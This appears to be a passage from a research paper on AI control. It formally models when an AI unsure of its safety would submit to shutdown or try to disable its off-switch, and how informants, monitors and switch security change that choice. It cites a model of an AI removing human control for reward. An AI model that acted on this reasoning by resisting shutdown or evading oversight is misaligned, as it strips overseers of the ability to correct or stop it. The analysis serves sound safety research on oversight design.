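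The calculations in the rest of this section extend the running example, except where they use a published model. Suppose the AI does not yet know whether it is safe. It can submit to the overseer's decision or try to avoid it, for instance by disabling the off-switch. An attempt succeeds with probability s, and the AI then runs whether or not it is safe. If the attempt fails, the overseer shuts the AI down. The AI cares only about running, the attempt has no other downside, and the informant does not affect s.

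If the AI submits to the shutdown decision when there is no informant, it can commit to its preferred disclosure rule and stay on in 87.5% of cases. With an opposed informant that brings out all the facts, it stays on in 70%. An AI with a 75% chance of avoiding the decision by rebelling therefore submits without the informant and rebels with it. The overseer added the informant to raise her average payoff from 0 to 0.7, but the rebellion lowers it to 0.75 × (−0.5), or about −0.38.

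A less effective informant can serve her better. Earlier, an informant with the overseer's own aims had to pay to investigate, which let the AI hide some unsafe cases. That also gives the AI more reason to submit:

| Informant | AI runs if it submits | Worth to the overseer if the AI submits | Worth to the overseer when s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Investigation costs 0.4 | 77.8% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
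| Investigation costs 0.2 | 73.7% | 0.55 | −0.38 |
| Investigation is free | 70% | 0.70 | −0.38 |

Securing the off-switch is a better response than hiring worse informants, since reducing s from 0.75 to 0.69 raises the overseer's payoff with the best informant from −0.38 to 0.70. The informant backfires only when s is between 0.7 and 0.875, because the AI never rebels below that range and rebels with or without an informant above it. If the overseer thinks s is either 0.75 or below 0.7, the best informant is still worth adding unless she puts the chance of 0.75 above about 65%.

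The result changes if the AI already knows its state. With an informant that reveals everything, a safe AI expects to stay on and submits, while an unsafe AI expects certain shutdown and rebels however small its chance of success, s. The overseer's payoff is then 0.7 − 1.2s. Without the informant, the preferred rule would keep an unsafe AI on in 58% of cases, so it would submit if s were below 58%. At those values of s, the informant still leaves the overseer better off, because 0.7 − 1.2s stays above 0. But she would see more attempts to disable the switch with the informant, and might wrongly conclude that it had made things worse.

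Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, analyses a related choice over time. The AI earns a reward r in each period it runs, values each period's reward at a fraction γ of the previous one's, and faces a probability p of shutdown per period. It can pay a one-off cost C to remove human control for good, and the attempt always succeeds. It gains by doing so when

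−C + γr/(1 − γ) > r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99 and a shutdown chance of p = 0.01, the AI will rebel unless doing so would lose it about 49 periods' reward. If an informant's reports doubled the chance of shutdown to 0.02, the loss would have to be about 65. Saklakov also notes that a human who foresees a rebellion will try to shut the AI down first. In the running example, doing so in time would return the overseer's payoff from −0.38 to 0.

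She can also make submission more attractive. Suppose an AI that submits and is found unsafe can expect to be repaired and later restarted, which is worth v to it, while one caught rebelling gets nothing. Submission with the best informant is then worth 0.7 + 0.3v, which exceeds 0.75 once v is above about 0.17. The AI has to believe the promise, so this works better for a developer with a record of keeping its promises.

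Hiding the informant would avoid the problem for a while. The AI would submit, expecting to run in 87.5% of cases, and the informant could then reveal everything. This would probably stop working once AIs came to expect hidden informants.

The overseer might do best to have the informant watch the off-switch as well as look for evidence of danger. The calculation assumed that the informant had no effect on s, the AI's chance of success, but a monitor doing both jobs could lower it. If s would otherwise be 75%, the monitor needs to catch and stop only about one attempt in 15 to bring it below 70%. The AI then does better to submit, and the overseer gets her 0.7. A developer should therefore plan disclosure and off-switch security together, and secure the switch before the AI learns that an informant is coming.
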